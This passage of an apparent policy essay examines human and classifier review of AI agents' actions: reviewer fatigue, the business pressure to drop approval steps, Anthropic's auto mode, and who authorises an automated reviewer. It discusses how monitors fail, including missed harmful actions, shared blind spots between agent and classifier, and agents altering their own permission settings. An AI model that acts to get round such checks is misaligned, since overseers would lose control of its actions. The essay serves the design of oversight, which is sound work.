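Mitchell and colleagues consider the objection that people will adapt to agents as they adapted to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns pages for a person to judge, whereas an agent takes actions that the person is expected to authorise while it is still working. They concede that monitoring reviewers is a form of workplace surveillance, and that employers could misuse the data to judge performance. Their paper gives reasons for the measures it lists, some of which are new, but few have been tested with people who approve agents' actions. The measures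 would also do little to help the company with 10,000 requests an hour, which would need twice as many reviewers if breaks and rotation halved the time each person spent reviewing.

The two sides agree on more than their conclusions suggest. Mitchell and colleagues support automated checks for anything that doesn't require judgment, and Anthropic says that auto mode is no substitute for careful human review of high-stakes infrastructure. They disagree about what to do when software outperforms careless reviewers. Anthropic compared its classifier with what it calls "an average user clicking through prompts". It did not compare it with a rested reviewer who saw ten requests a day and had the relevant facts, so its figures cannot show that software would outperform that reviewer too.

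Automated review is the better choice for large numbers of routine actions, because no redesign will let a person read 10,000 requests an hour. The proposals of Mitchell and colleagues become practical, and more necessary, for the few actions left to human reviewers. A reviewer who takes over after repeated blocks faces an unusual problem she has had little practice with, as Bainbridge would have predicted.

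### Pressure to remove approval steps

Some companies will remove approval steps even where they work. Brandwine said that Amazon weighs the risk of untested software against the risk of "falling behind", and Garman said that customers hold back from using agents because they don't trust them. Anthropic reports that business customers who use auto mode complete about 25% more code changes. Early adopters may have been more productive anyway, but a manager whose competitor quotes such a figure will find it hard to defend an approval queue.

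The benefits of removing an approval step also arrive sooner than the harm. A manager sees the extra output within weeks, while a disaster that the step would have prevented may come years later and may hurt customers more than the company. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026), which draws lessons for AI from earlier disasters, including Chernobyl, lists "permanent rush cultures" among their causes and identifies the same pattern in talk of an AI race. It also warns against relying on guard models to make a whole system safe, because parts that each work correctly can still interact to cause a disaster.

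A company can reasonably drop a review step that catches nothing in order to move faster. Before deciding, it can test the step by planting requests, and compare the delays the step causes with what it has stopped. When the harm would fall on outsiders, a company that keeps an effective step still accepts delays that its competitors can avoid. A law or licence that requires the step of every competitor removes that disadvantage. This is a strong argument for making a few veto points compulsory, but not all of them, because companies would respond to a burdensome general rule by hiring the cheapest reviewers they could find.

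### Authorizing the automated reviewer

In auto mode, a classifier approves an agent's actions, but people still decide whether and how it may do so. Anthropic writes the fixed part of the classifier's instructions, which is the same for everyone and includes how to interpret a user's consent. The customer can specify which systems to trust, which actions to block and which exceptions to allow. An administrator can make auto mode the default or switch it off for the whole organisation. Garner Health, for example, made it the default for all 550 employees.

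Many individual users made no such decision, because auto mode became the default in August 2026 unless they had already chosen another setting. They can switch back with a keystroke, but most people leave defaults alone, so in practice Anthropic authorised the reviewer on their behalf. Anthropic also sells the agent under review. It has good reason to want a safe product, but users notice immediately when the reviewer wrongly blocks an action and may never notice when it misses a harmful one. When both the agent and the classifier are Claude models, they may share blind spots.

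A company also has no authority over other organisations' agents. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, point out that failures can arise between the agents of different organisations, where no single organisation's controls reach. One failure they examine is oversight that "saturates faster than humans can intervene". If a supplier's agent negotiates with a customer's, each company can authorise a reviewer for its own side, but nobody has authorised one for the whole exchange.

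If another program checked the classifier, somebody would still have to authorise that program. At some point a person has to accept the risk, and that decision deserves more care than any single approval because it replaces many of them. A two-person rule would suit it, with at least one approver whose targets don't depend on the agents' output. Both approvers should see the classifier's miss rate on the company's own planted cases and the list of actions that still need a person. Neither the agent nor its users should be able to change that list, and auto mode's default rules block an agent from changing its own permission settings. The approval should name a version of the software and expire when the vendor replaces it, because a miss rate measured on the old classifier is weak evidence of how the new one will perform.
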